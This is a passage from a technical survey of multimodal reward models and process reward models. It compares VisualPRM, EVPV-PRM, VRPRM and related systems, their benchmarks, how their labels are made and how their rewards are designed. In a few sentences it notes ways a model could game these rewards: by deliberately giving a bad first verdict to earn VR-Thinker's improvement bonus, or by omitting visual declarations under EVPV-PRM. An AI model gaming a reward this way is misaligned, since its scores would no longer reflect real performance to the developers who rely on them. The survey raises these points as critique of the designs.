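| Imitating GPT-4o's analyses only | 64.8% |
| StableReinforce without the limit on ratios | 67.4% |
| StableReinforce without the advantage filter | 69.0% |
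| Full StableReinforce | 71.9% |

Reinforcement learning improved on imitation alone by 7.1 points and shortened the analyses by about 15%. Without the consistency reward, the outputs were too unreliable for a stable score.

Reasoning accounts for only part of the 15.5-point lead over the scalar model. R1-Reward reads both answers side by side, while the scalar model scores each one separately. Zhang, Lu and colleagues believe this direct comparison explains much of the advantage of even the imitation-only version.

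A majority vote over 15 judgments raised R1-Reward's accuracy to 76.5%. At least one of the 15 was right for nearly every pair, but 15 random guesses between two verdicts would include the right one 99.997% of the time. That near-perfect rate is therefore weak evidence for the team's conclusion that the model has the potential to classify every pair correctly.

### Omni-Reward: scalar and reasoning versions

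Jin and colleagues compared a scalar and a reasoning reward model on more kinds of input. Their benchmark has 3,725 response pairs from nine tasks involving text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Each pair has a written criterion, so the better response can change with what the user asks for.

The scalar version learned from 317,000 pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The reasoning version learned from 10,000 pairs with GRPO, without first imitating a stronger model. When the judge could also declare a tie, the published averages were 65.4% for the scalar version and 60.2% for the reasoning version, but the first average includes two audio tasks that the reasoning version can't handle. On the seven tasks both can do, the scalar version averaged 64.8% and led on six, while the reasoning version did better on the seventh, judging generated images.

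This result shows that a scalar model with enough data can compete with reasoning models. We can't conclude that scalar models are better, because the two versions also have different starting models and the scalar one was trained on more than 30 times as much data. On VL-RewardBench, the scalar version judged about 94.2% of the hallucination pairs correctly, the reasoning version about 90.2%, and R1-Reward 85.7%. All three learned partly from RLAIF-V, a dataset designed to reduce hallucinations, so this data may explain much of their success in this category.

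The written criteria mattered too. When Jin and colleagues removed the training pairs that included them, the scalar version's average fell from 65.4% to 58.7%.

### VR-Thinker: looking again at the video

With video, a judge usually sees only a few frames. If it receives 8 frames from a 173-frame video, it sees about one in 22, so it may miss an object that disappears for ten frames, and more reasoning about the same 8 frames cannot help.

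Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VR-Thinker*, let the reward model request additional frames while it reasons. It examines the first frames, writes a provisional verdict with its confidence, and asks for others if it needs more evidence. Each frame takes about 500 tokens, so the system removes older requested frames after a set number of rounds, and the model keeps a short written summary of them. The total number of tokens is then roughly

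$$(N_{\text{in}} + p\,N_{\text{ex}})\,V,$$

where $N_{\text{in}}$ is the number of initial frames, $N_{\text{ex}}$ the number requested per round, $p$ the number of rounds they remain, and $V$ the tokens per frame. With 8 initial frames, 4 new ones per round and a memory of two rounds, this comes to 8,000 tokens, however many rounds the model uses. Reading all 173 frames would take 86,500.

Training follows the same three stages as UnifiedReward-Think, but the accuracy reward covers three separate aspects of the videos as well as the overall verdict. Each of these four judgments has three options (first video, second video or tie), which gives 81 possible combinations instead of 3, so guessing rarely earns the full reward.

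The model also earns a bonus when its verdict improves from one round to the next. These improvements add up to the accuracy of the last verdict minus that of the first, so the model could increase its bonus by deliberately giving a bad first verdict. Another reward encourages the model to request frames, because it could otherwise reason in text alone.

VR-Thinker scored 82.3% on GenAI-Bench and 80.5% on VideoGen-RewardBench, two sets of comparisons between generated videos. The VR-Thinker paper reports 80.4% and 79.1% for UnifiedReward-Think, but UnifiedReward-Think's own paper reports the same scores as VR-Thinker's, so the lead may come from differences in testing. The results for long videos are better evidence of a lead. On the longest tenth of each of three datasets, VR-Thinker's accuracy dropped by less than one point compared with the full set, while UnifiedReward-Think's dropped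 by 2.3 to 4.0 points. VR-Thinker did worse when it received random frames instead of the ones it requested, so its choice of frames matters.

### Current scores for text answers

*DT2IT-MRM* (2026) lists three main benchmarks for judging text answers about images: VL-RewardBench, Multimodal RewardBench with 4,711 released pairs, and MM-RLHF-RewardBench with 170. The best judges scored 72% on *Multimodal RewardBench* when Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) introduced it. The table uses results from *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026).

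| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.0 | 64.6 | 71.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.6 | 78.2 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 82.4 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.1 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| R1-Reward, 7B | 71.4 | 82.2 | 80.6 |
| Skywork-VL-Reward, scalar, 7B | 69.0 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| Yang, Ma and colleagues' scalar model, 4B | 82.2 | 73.2 | 92.4 |

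No judge leads on all three benchmarks. On the smallest, a score of 80% has a standard error of about three points, so many of the differences there could be due to chance. General-purpose models have no clear advantage over much smaller reward models.

The 4-billion-parameter model reads all candidate answers in one pass and then scores each one. It can therefore compare them without generating any text, and it processes the image only once, which made it up to 3.9 times as fast with four candidates. In a controlled comparison on six benchmarks, reading the answers together raised average accuracy from 54.0% to 64.8% with one starting model, but only from 63.0% to 65.1% with another. This supports the view that part of R1-Reward's lead over its scalar baseline comes from seeing both answers. The score of 82.2 needs confirmation, though, because the version in the controlled comparison scored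 only 62.1 on VL-RewardBench.

Asking an untrained judge to reason does not reliably replace training. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), prompting Qwen3-VL models to use a rubric made them better judges, but prompting them for a chain of thought did not consistently help.

### Current scores for generated images

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* covers generated images, edited images, responses that mix text and images, and visual reasoning, with 1,000 pairs for each.

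| Judge | Text-to-image | Editing | Mixed text and images | Visual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored between 74% and 80% on the four tasks, while people agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. The way the pairs were chosen exaggerates this gap. For the first three tasks, Hu and colleagues removed pairs on which almost all of nine AI judges agreed, then pairs on which people disagreed, which left pairs that are clear to people but difficult for models.

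Specialized reward models are improving but still trail the best general-purpose models. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write yes/no criteria for each image, check them and give a score. It reached 65.8% on the text-to-image task after supervised training and 67.9% after reinforcement learning. On the editing task it scored 58.2%, compared with 74.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their model scores each image separately, which makes small differences between images harder to detect but gives a score that developers can use directly as a training reward.

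Benchmark accuracy is a useful but incomplete guide to how well a judge works in practice. Hu and colleagues found that judges that scored higher on the team's benchmark also chose better outputs in Best-of-N. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) cites a correlation above 0.9 between VL-RewardBench accuracy and Best-of-N accuracy for generative judges, but argues that the benchmark can stop being informative for scalar models.

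Training an image generator is a more direct test. Bai and colleagues used their reward model to train BAGEL, an open image generator, and its score on a test with long prompts rose from 75.6 to 81.4. For an image-editing model, their reward model worked about as well as one with 72 billion parameters, and it preserved more of the reward variation that GRPO needs within each group of outputs.

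## Judging steps when images are involved

A step in an answer about an image often both describes what the image shows and draws a conclusion from it. One score covers both, so a low score is hard to interpret.

Suppose a diagram shows a blue angle of 70° on a protractor, and the problem asks for half of it. A protractor has two scales that run in opposite directions, so the line that crosses 70 on one scale crosses 110 on the other. The policy model reads the wrong scale. Its first step is "The blue angle is 110°," and its second is "110 ÷ 2 = 55," so it answers 55° instead of 35°. Whether a process reward model catches the mistake in the first step depends on how it reads the protractor itself.

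| Policy model's reading | Reward model's reading | Likely score for step 1 | Is the score right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70° | 70° | high | yes |
| 110° | 70° | low | yes |
| 70° | 110° | low | no |
| 110° | 110° | high | no |

A low score on the first step can mean that the policy model or the reward model misread the diagram. On the second step, it can also mean that the policy model made a division error. A developer would want the policy model to look again if it misread the diagram and to redo the calculation if it made that error, but would want to ignore the score if the reward model misread the diagram.

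If each model reads the protractor correctly 80% of the time, independently of the other, they disagree in 32% of cases, and the reward model is wrong in half of those. In another 4%, both make the same mistake and the misreading gets a high score. Shared mistakes are probably more common in practice, because the reward model reads "the blue angle is 110°" before scoring it, which may bias its own reading of the protractor.

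Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, sorted the incorrect steps in VisualProcessBench, a benchmark described below, by cause. Misreading the image was the largest category, ahead of faulty logic and calculation errors. (Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the causes, and people reviewed only some of them.)

### VisualPRM

In *VisualPRM* (March 2025), Wang, Gao and colleagues applied Monte Carlo labeling to problems with images. They sampled four solutions to each problem from the open InternVL2.5 models and merged steps in any solution that had more than 12. A model wrote 16 continuations from each step, and they labeled the steps by the "any success" rule. This produced about 400,000 labeled solutions with 2 million steps in total, which required roughly 32 million continuations.

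That rule is especially lenient on multiple-choice questions. With four options, a model that guesses at random gets at least one of 16 continuations right 99% of the time, however badly the earlier steps misread the image. Only about 10% of the steps in the training set are labeled "incorrect". But a stricter rule, which required more than a quarter of the continuations to succeed, made the reward model slightly worse at finding errors.

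VisualPRM is a scalar model with 8 billion parameters. It reads the image, the question and the steps in one pass and gives the probability of a "+" after each step. An answer's score is the average of its step scores. Wang, Gao and colleagues also tried labeling each step by whether the success rate rose from the previous step. That version did much worse, and they attribute this to noise in the automatic labels.

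To test the model, the team built VisualProcessBench from 2,866 solutions to problems in five existing benchmarks. Human annotators labeled all 26,950 steps as correct, incorrect or neutral, where neutral steps involve no reasoning or add no information. Unlike in ProcessBench, models must find every wrong step, so later steps that recover from an error can count as correct. The score is macro F1, and the original test leaves out neutral steps.

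Thirteen people labeled the steps in three days, averaging about 690 steps per person per day, or one every 42 seconds in an eight-hour day. The team reviewed about 10% of the solutions and sent faulty batches back, but some mistakes remain. In one published example, a solution correctly finds the range of eight sales figures by subtracting 81 from 97 to get 16, but the annotators marked these steps incorrect.

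VisualPRM scored 62.0 on the benchmark, close to Gemini 2.0 Flash (62.3) and above GPT-4o (60.3). Most open vision-language models scored close to the 50.0 that Wang, Gao and colleagues give for random guessing, and they tended to mark every step as correct. InternVL2.5-8B, for example, had an F1 score of 76.8 on correct steps and 19.2 on incorrect ones.

### How much of the Best-of-N gain comes from VisualPRM

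Using VisualPRM to choose among eight answers raised the 78-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 46.0% to 51.9%. The gain ranged from 0.7 points on MMMU, a set of college-level questions, to 12.1 points on DynaMath, which tests whether a model can solve several variants of the same problem.

These gains are relative to a single answer, which a majority vote would also have beaten. Wang, Gao and colleagues report the majority-vote result for the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 model, whose accuracy with one answer was 32.8%.

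| Method of choosing | 8 candidates | 128 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 38.8% | 40.9% |
| Outcome reward model | 39.7% | 39.7% |
| VisualPRM | 41.2% | 44.0% |

With eight candidates, voting alone yields 6.0 of the 8.4 points. VisualPRM's lead over both voting and the outcome model grows with the number of candidates. The comparison with the outcome model is fairly well controlled because the two models had nearly the same training data, except that the outcome model's data had one label per answer instead of one per step.

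VisualPRM also helps on problems without images, raising a 7-billion-parameter text model's accuracy on MATH from 75.5% to 81.6%. Much of what it learned may therefore be how to check reasoning in general, which would help it choose better answers even if it read diagrams poorly.

To find the causes of VisualPRM's mistakes, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025, *TIM-PRM*) examined a random sample from VisualProcessBench by hand and sorted 57 steps that the model had misjudged.

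| Cause of VisualPRM's mistake | Steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a misreading of the image | 20 | 35.1% |
| Low score for a harmless first step | 19 | 33.3% |
| Overlooked a wrong fact or formula | 8 | 14.0% |
| Low score for a correct final step | 6 | 10.5% |
| Other | 4 | 7.0% |

The low scores for first and final steps make up 44% of the sample, and Kuang and colleagues attribute them to the rollout labels. A first step often just restates the problem, but it still gets a low success rate if the problem is hard, because few continuations succeed. In one of VisualPRM's training examples, the task is to find the date in a letter. The first step is only a statement that a series of steps will follow, and 1 of 16 continuations from that step reached the reference answer. If none had, the step would have been labeled "incorrect".

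Better labels could reduce these errors, but they would not necessarily help the reward model read images accurately. Some of the later models improve the labels or the form of the judgment, and others are designed to read the image more reliably.

### Cleaner labels and fewer problems

Strong completers tend to make wrong steps look correct, and weak ones tend to make correct steps look wrong. According to *GM-PRM* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), Athena-PRM uses the agreement between a strong and a weak completer to improve its labels. It also starts from an outcome reward model and repeats examples of incorrect steps during training, because they are rare.

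Agreement between the two completers is useful when they fail for different reasons. If both tend to use the wrong scale on a protractor, both will fail after a correct first step, and their agreement will seem to confirm a wrong label. Steps they disagree on are also likely to come from problems of medium difficulty for the two models, so discarding them changes the mix of problems in the training set.

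Wang, Guan and colleagues group Qwen-VL-PRM with projects that study training choices and supervision focused on perception. Labels aimed at perception could teach a reward model to check whether a step describes the image correctly, which labels based on the final answer do only indirectly. In the scores Wang, Guan and colleagues list, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-VL-PRM gets 58.6 on VisualProcessBench, below VisualPRM's 62.0, so this approach has no clear advantage on that test.

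*MM-PRM* (2025) reduces the number of problems instead. Its developers collected 10,000 school mathematics problems with images and checkable answers, then used OmegaPRM's search to produce about 747,000 step labels, with up to 1,000 rollouts per problem. When Kuang and colleagues tested the model on VisualProcessBench, it scored 55.5, almost the same as the 55.9 they measured for VisualPRM. Thousands of varied solutions to a limited set of problems can apparently replace a much broader set of problems. However, the reward model started from a policy model that the developers had already trained on about 4 million mathematics examples.

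The choice between soft and hard labels mattered a great deal here. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen answers on 500 test problems, each with 16 candidate answers. A single answer from the same policy model was correct 33.9% of the time.

| Training labels | Average step score | Minimum step score |
|---|---|---|
| Soft: share of successful rollouts | 43.0% | 37.4% |
| Hard: any success | 34.4% | 36.8% |

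With hard labels and averaged scores, the reward model was barely better than picking an answer at random. *MM-PRM* attributes the advantage of soft labels to the uncertainty they preserve, such as a low success rate on a visually complex problem. But when each answer was judged by its lowest step score, the difference between soft and hard labels shrank to 0.6 points, or three problems out of 500. VisualPRM, moreover, got good results with hard labels and averaged scores. The advantage of soft labels may therefore depend on how OmegaPRM samples its steps, and it does not establish a general rule for images.

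### Several scores for each step

Separate scores for seeing and reasoning would remove some of the ambiguity in the protractor example. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program*, train a reward model called SVIP-Reward to give three. To get the labels, they have GPT-4o mini solve a visual task by writing a program, one block at a time. The program can call other models, for example to find an object in the image. Running it produces a label of each type for every block:

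- Relevance: the block runs without an error.
- Logic: its logical operations pass automatic tests.
- Attribute: other models confirm what the called functions returned, such as the type of an object.

A language model then rewrites each block as a step in ordinary text, and the step keeps the block's three labels. If a program misread the protractor but halved the number correctly, the first step would ideally pass on relevance and logic but fail on attribute, which would identify the problem as misreading.

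The reward model is worse at this than its average accuracy suggests. On a test set of 5,509 steps, the 7-billion-parameter version predicted 70.7% of the labels correctly overall, but 92.3% for relevance, 61.0% for logic and 58.9% for attributes, the label closest to misreading. The high average comes mostly from recognizing steps whose program failed to run, a failure that doesn't occur in solutions written directly in text.

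Keeping the labels separate still seems worthwhile. When Gao and colleagues merged them into one label that required all three to be positive, average accuracy fell to 66.8%. The method needs no human labels, but it inherits the errors of the models that the programs call. If the models that cross-check an attribute make the same mistake, the label will be wrong.

### Written analyses and corrections

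GM-PRM writes out what each step is meant to do, whether it matches the image, and whether its logic is sound. It stops at the first wrong step and writes a corrected version. In the protractor example, it might write that the step is meant to read the angle, that the reading uses the wrong scale, and that the correct reading is 70°.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o write such analyses for geometry and function problems from VisualPRM's training set. They kept about 20,000 examples where GPT-4o agreed with the rollout labels, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate them. GM-PRM is a reasoning process reward model that takes images, but it was trained without reinforcement learning. The team also kept the image encoder fixed, so any improvement in reading diagrams had to come from how the language part of the network used the same visual features.

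The corrections allow a different form of Best-of-N. The policy model first writes four answers. If GM-PRM finds an error in an answer, the policy model continues from the corrected step. Otherwise, it writes a new answer. GM-PRM then chooses among all eight. On five benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of a 78-billion-parameter InternVL3 model from 48.5% to 52.1%. On WeMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, the method beat majority voting by 3.5 to 4.9 points across three policy models.

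Most of this improvement seems to come from choosing well among the eight answers. For three smaller policy models, Zhang, Yan and colleagues also counted how often at least one of the eight answers was correct. Ordinary sampling produced a correct answer for 62.5%, 62.7% and 65.3% of the problems, and sampling with corrections raised these figures by only 0.9, 1.3 and 0.9 points. A correction can also introduce an error. If GM-PRM itself misreads the protractor, it replaces a correct 70° with 110°, and the policy model continues from the wrong value.

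A later model, VisualSPARK, writes a rationale for each verdict that shows which reading of the image the verdict rests on, though someone still has to check that reading against the image. Ghasemlou built it in *Auditable Step Verification for Vision-Language Reasoning* because a reward based only on final answers cannot distinguish misreading an image from bad reasoning. The model reached a macro F1 of 81.3%, but it was tested on different solutions from those in VisualProcessBench, so the figure is not comparable with VisualPRM's 62.0.

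### Asking about the image without repeating the claim

TIM-PRM is designed to keep the reward model from agreeing with a false claim. A vision-language model given the question "Is the blue angle 110°?" may answer yes because the question suggests that answer. TIM-PRM instead learns to generate an open question, such as "What is the size of the blue angle?", and then compares the reply with the step.

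For each step, the model writes a plan of what to check. If it needs evidence from the image, it queries an external tool. It then writes an analysis and a verdict. Kuang and colleagues had a larger Qwen model write examples of this procedure, kept those whose verdicts matched reliable rollout labels, and gave extra weight to solutions that contain errors.

TIM-PRM's scores on VisualProcessBench are less impressive than its design. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 61.7, but a Qwen3-VL model of the same size without this training already scored 61.1. The gain was much larger at 2 billion parameters, from 51.1 to 60.3. Perhaps a larger model already resists false claims fairly well, or perhaps training a model to imitate procedures mainly helps a small one give usable verdicts.

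Kuang and colleagues report a wide lead for TIM-PRM over VisualPRM because VisualPRM scored 55.9 in their own test, below its published 62.0. Using the published score, the two models are about equal overall. The treatment of neutral steps may explain part of the gap between VisualPRM's two scores. The VisualPRM team excluded these steps, whereas Kuang and colleagues counted them as correct. First steps that only restate the problem are often neutral, and VisualPRM tends to score them low, so counting them as correct lowers its result. TIM-PRM's clearer advantage, according to its developers, is in finding the first incorrect step.

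An open question doesn't suggest an answer, but the tool's reply can still be wrong. If the tool also uses the wrong scale, it will return 110° on its own, and the reward model will have what looks like independent support for the wrong verdict.

### Checking visual premises once per problem

Tool calls also take time. Wang, Guan and colleagues estimate that TIM-PRM calls its tool for about 21% of steps, or about 17 calls for eight candidates with ten steps each. Their own method, from March 2026, extracts facts from the image once and reuses them for every step of every candidate.

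The method is called explicit visual premise verification, and the reward model built around it is EVPV-PRM. The policy model has to state, next to each step, the visual fact that the step depends on, or that there is none. Separately, a trained extractor reads the image and the question and lists measurements, relations and parts, each with a confidence. The system compares each claim with the list and gives it a support score $p_j$ between 0 and 1. With $M$ claims in the solution, these combine into one reliability score:

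$$r = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{M} (p_j + \epsilon)\right)^{1/M}, \qquad \alpha(r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(r - 0.5)}}.$$

The constant $\epsilon$, one millionth, keeps $r$ from being exactly zero. Because $r$ is a geometric mean, one unsupported claim brings it close to zero. A step verifier gives every step a base reward between −1 and 1. The system multiplies this reward by $\alpha$ if the step depends on the image, while other steps keep their full reward.

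In the protractor example, suppose each solution makes two visual claims: the size of the angle and the position of one of its sides. The extractor has read 70°.

| Policy model's reading | Support for the two claims | Reliability r | Factor α | A base reward of 0.8 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70° | 0.95 and 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 110° | 0 and 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.005 |

The misreading no longer earns a high reward, even if the step verifier accepted it. However, the factor shrinks negative rewards too, because it treats any score as uncertain when the visual evidence is in doubt. If the verifier had correctly given the misreading −0.9, the result would be about −0.006, and the solution would rise in the ranking even though the verifier had already found its mistake.

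The comparison of numbers is also loose, because a claimed value counts as supported if it differs from the extracted value by less than 15% of the claimed value. In the earlier pen problem, the photograph shows 7 boxes and the policy model counts 8. The difference is 12.5%, so the wrong count would pass. A tolerance makes sense for lengths estimated from a drawing but is a poor fit for counts.

EVPV-PRM has 7 billion parameters and scored 67.5 on VisualProcessBench. The table lists it with the other published scores, which were not all measured using the same procedure.

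| Reward model or judge | Macro F1 | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| MM-PRM, 8B | 55.5 | Kuang and colleagues |
| Qwen-VL-PRM, 7B | 58.6 | Wang, Guan and colleagues |
| TIM-PRM, 8B | 61.7 | Kuang and colleagues |
| VisualPRM, 8B | 62.0 | Wang, Gao and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 67.1 | Wang, Guan and colleagues |
| EVPV-PRM, 7B | 67.5 | Wang, Guan and colleagues |

The factor $\alpha$ probably contributes little to this score. The benchmark test counts a step as correct if its reward is positive, and multiplying by a positive number cannot change a sign. The step verifier seems to benefit mainly from receiving the extracted facts as text. Without them, the score fell to 62.1, and with the facts shuffled, it fell to 59.8. (The paper does report small changes when it varies the threshold of 0.5 in the formula for $\alpha$, which this account does not explain.)

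Other judges also improved when Wang, Guan and colleagues added the method. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.5 points, Qwen3-VL-235B gained 6.9, and four others gained between 0.7 and 2.8. Human annotators checked the extractor and found that 82% of its statements about the image were true and that it captured 92% of the facts needed for the solution. It was least precise about relations, such as which lines are parallel, where 74% of its statements were true.

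EVPV-PRM chose answers better than VisualPRM on average, but not on every test. With eight candidate answers from InternVL2.5 models, its average lead on the six benchmarks that both papers cover was 1.3 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 1.0 for the 26-billion and 4.2 for the 38-billion. The VisualPRM figures match those in its own paper, so the two reward models probably chose from different sets of answers. On the vision-only part of MathVerse, where a method for checking images ought to do well, EVPV-PRM trailed by more than six points with the two smaller InternVL2.5 models (29.5% against 35.8%, and 32.5% against 39.1%).

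The method also relies on the policy model to declare what it took from the image. In an audit of 1,780 steps, the three InternVL2.5 models left out 5.9% of the declarations they should have made, and the smallest left out 10.6%. Wang, Guan and colleagues think a model has little incentive to omit declarations, which is reasonable for Best-of-N with a fixed policy model. But because steps without a declaration keep their full reward, a policy model trained by reinforcement learning could learn to omit declarations when its visual claims are doubtful.

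### When a step is a click

The same ambiguity arises when an agent operates a phone or computer. Each step is an action such as a tap or click, and the evidence is a screenshot. Suppose the task is to make sure Wi-Fi is on, and the switch is already on. If the agent misreads the switch as off and proposes to tap it, a critic that accepts this reading will approve the tap, which would turn Wi-Fi off. If the agent reads the switch correctly and proposes to stop, a critic that misreads it will reject the right decision.

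When an agent operates a device, a wrong tap has real effects, unlike a wrong line of algebra. If the agent turned Wi-Fi off by mistake, a screenshot taken afterwards would show the error and the agent could tap again. But if the tap sent a payment or deleted a file, the screenshot would come too late to undo the mistake. Critics for these agents therefore often judge an action before it happens, using the current screen and a guess about what will follow.

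GUI-Critic-R1 (2025) reasons in writing about the likely result of a proposed action, gives a verdict, and suggests what to do instead. Its training uses a variant of GRPO that rewards the suggestion as well as the format and the verdict. It judges single steps, takes images, reasons before its verdict and learned to judge by reinforcement learning, so it has all four of the features used to classify reward models. OS-Oracle, from later in 2025, extends the approach to phones, websites and desktop programs. Its training combines supervised learning with a form of GRPO meant to keep the critic's reasoning and verdict consistent.

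Rewarding the critic's suggested action reduces how much it gains from a lucky verdict. A critic can guess "wrong" and be right half the time, but it is much less likely to name a better action without understanding the screen. The reward still needs a reference for what counts as better, which is a weakness because many tasks have several good next actions. The labels for the one-token phone critic in *GAIA* had the same weakness.

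Rollouts could in principle show that all of these actions are good, since the agent can finish the task after any of them. But they require returning to exactly the same state many times. Doing so is easy for a written solution and possible in a simulated phone, but not in a real account after the agent has sent a message. Developers who can't reset the environment have to rely on recorded actions or another model's assessments.

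Screens have an advantage over photographs and diagrams because many programs provide screen readers with a list of the buttons and switches on the screen, including their positions and states. A critic could use this list to check whether a switch is on instead of judging by its color. EVPV-PRM similarly compares a claim with extracted facts, but the program's list is a more reliable source. The list can be incomplete or missing, particularly in games and custom-drawn interfaces, so the critic would sometimes still have to read the screenshot.

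## VRPRM: one model that combines all four choices

VRPRM is a vision-language reward model that writes an analysis of a solution and then scores each step. Part of its training was reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues, mostly at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, first published it in August 2025. By October 2026 they had replaced the starting model, the training data and the reward, so results from the two dates come from different models.

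VRPRM (2026) finds wrong steps better than VisualPRM and slightly better than EVPV-PRM. Its reported results for choosing among answers are much more impressive but harder to explain.

### Keeping only clear labels

The labels come from rollouts. VRPRM uses the raw version of the dataset that Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *VisualPRM400K*, built for VisualPRM, in which each step has a success rate $q_t$. VisualPRM counts any success as a good step. Chen and colleagues use two thresholds and give no label in between:

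$$y_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q_t \ge 0.75 \\ 0 & \text{if } q_t \le 0.125 \\ \text{none} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With 16 rollouts, a good step has at least 12 successes and a bad one at most 2. The table applies both rules to the five-step solution used earlier to compare rollout labels. Step 3 of that solution is very probably a mistake.

| Step | Successes out of 16 | "Any success" label | VRPRM label |
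|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | good | good |
| 2 | 11 | good | none |
| 3 | 2 | good | bad |
| 4 | 2 | good | bad |
| 5 | 0 | bad | bad |

The thresholds catch the mistake at step 3 and remove most of the labels that depend on luck. If the true success rate after a step is 50%, 16 rollouts produce a "good" label only 3.8% of the time and a "bad" label 0.2% of the time.

But they also make it more common for a correct step to be labeled bad. Suppose the completer solves a hard problem 10% of the time, and the first step is correct but doesn't make the problem any easier. The "any success" rule labels this step bad 19% of the time, compared with 79% for VRPRM's rule. VRPRM's rule also labels as bad the harmless first sentence in the example about the date in a letter, which VisualPRM's rule labels good.

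Chen and colleagues acknowledge that "high-confidence" describes their filter and does not mean that a person verified the label.

### One analysis, then one-token verdicts

The first training stage is supervised. A larger model, Kimi-K2.6, reads the image, the question, the reference answer and the whole solution, reasons about them, and marks each step 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues keep its output only if the marks agree with the rollout labels. In a second call, without the image, Kimi-K2.6 condenses its reasoning into at most 180 words.

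This produced 1,378 training conversations. The median analysis is 779 characters long. The solutions contain 7,241 steps, of which 5,592 have a clear label. The other steps stay in the conversation to keep the solution complete, but they don't count towards the loss.

The student is Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a vision-language model that its developers had already trained to reason. It first writes one analysis of the whole solution. It then receives the steps one at a time, together with its earlier verdicts, and scores each step with a single token, 0 or 1.

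This takes much less text than writing a separate analysis for every step, as GenPRM does, and it guarantees exactly one verdict per step. The drawback is that every verdict depends on the same short analysis. In the protractor problem, where the policy model read 110° instead of 70°, an analysis that accepts 110° will probably lead the model to approve the first step, and then the second as well, since 110 ÷ 2 is 55.

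In one example in the appendix where the method works, the task is to decide which of two sets a figure belongs to. One candidate solution miscounts the shaded petals at step 3. VRPRM's score falls to almost zero at that step and stays low for the conclusions that depend on it. Every step of a correct solution scores 1.0.

### The reward for a judgment

The second stage uses reinforcement learning on 40,000 solutions with step labels but no written analyses. Here Chen and colleagues discard any solution with even one unclear step label, so they would discard the five-step solution in the table above. This probably removes many correct solutions to hard problems, because their success rates have to pass through the middle range as they rise from low to high.

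For each solution, the model writes an analysis followed by a list of verdicts, and it receives the reward

$$R = 0.92\,R_{\text{step}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.03\,R_{\text{think}},$$

$$R_{\text{step}} = 0.85 \min(F,\, R_{\text{count}}) + 0.15\,R_{\text{count}}.$$

$F$ is the macro F1 of the verdicts within that one solution. $R_{\text{count}}$ is 1 minus the ratio of missing or extra verdicts to steps, with a minimum of 0. $R_{\text{format}}$ rewards the required layout. $R_{\text{think}}$ is 1 for an analysis of 80 to 1,200 characters and falls to 0 at 2,400.

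Suppose the true labels are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and the model predicts 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, missing the first bad step. For good steps, precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so the F1 score is 0.8. For bad steps, precision is 1 and recall is 2/3, which also gives 0.8. The macro F1 is therefore 0.8, and because the number of verdicts is correct, the step term is 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.83. The table compares this with other predictions, assuming full marks for format and length.

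| Prediction | Macro F1 | Count | Step term | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 (one missing) | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.38 | 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.29 | 1.0 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Plain accuracy would give the all-ones prediction 0.40 and the all-zeros prediction 0.60, so macro F1 gives a lower reward than accuracy for repeating the same verdict every time. The grading also helps GRPO, because a judgment with one mistake gets a different reward from one with three.

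Format and length can strongly affect training despite their small weights, because standard GRPO divides reward differences by the group's standard deviation. If four outputs give identical verdicts and one has an analysis of 1,800 characters, that output's reward is only 0.015 lower, but its advantage is −1.73, the same as for a serious mistake in a group that is otherwise correct.

### What happened during reinforcement learning

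Training ran for 600 updates, each using 32 solutions with 16 sampled judgments per solution. This produced 307,200 judgments but covered only 19,200 solutions, fewer than half of the 40,000 examples in the pool. Chen and colleagues used group-relative advantages, as in GRPO, with a clipping rule that limits the change in an output's average token probability rather than in each token's probability.

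Between the first 50 updates and the last 50, the average total reward rose only slightly, from 0.457 to 0.465, and the average macro F1 rose from 0.411 to 0.420. On held-out examples, the reward peaked at update 150 and was slightly lower at the end.

These averages are also surprisingly low. About 43% of the solutions in the pool are "positive" examples. If this means that all their steps are good, a judge that gave every step a verdict of 1 would earn the full step term on these solutions and at least 0.15 on each of the others. Its average would be at least 0.52, compared with 0.45 for VRPRM at the end of training.

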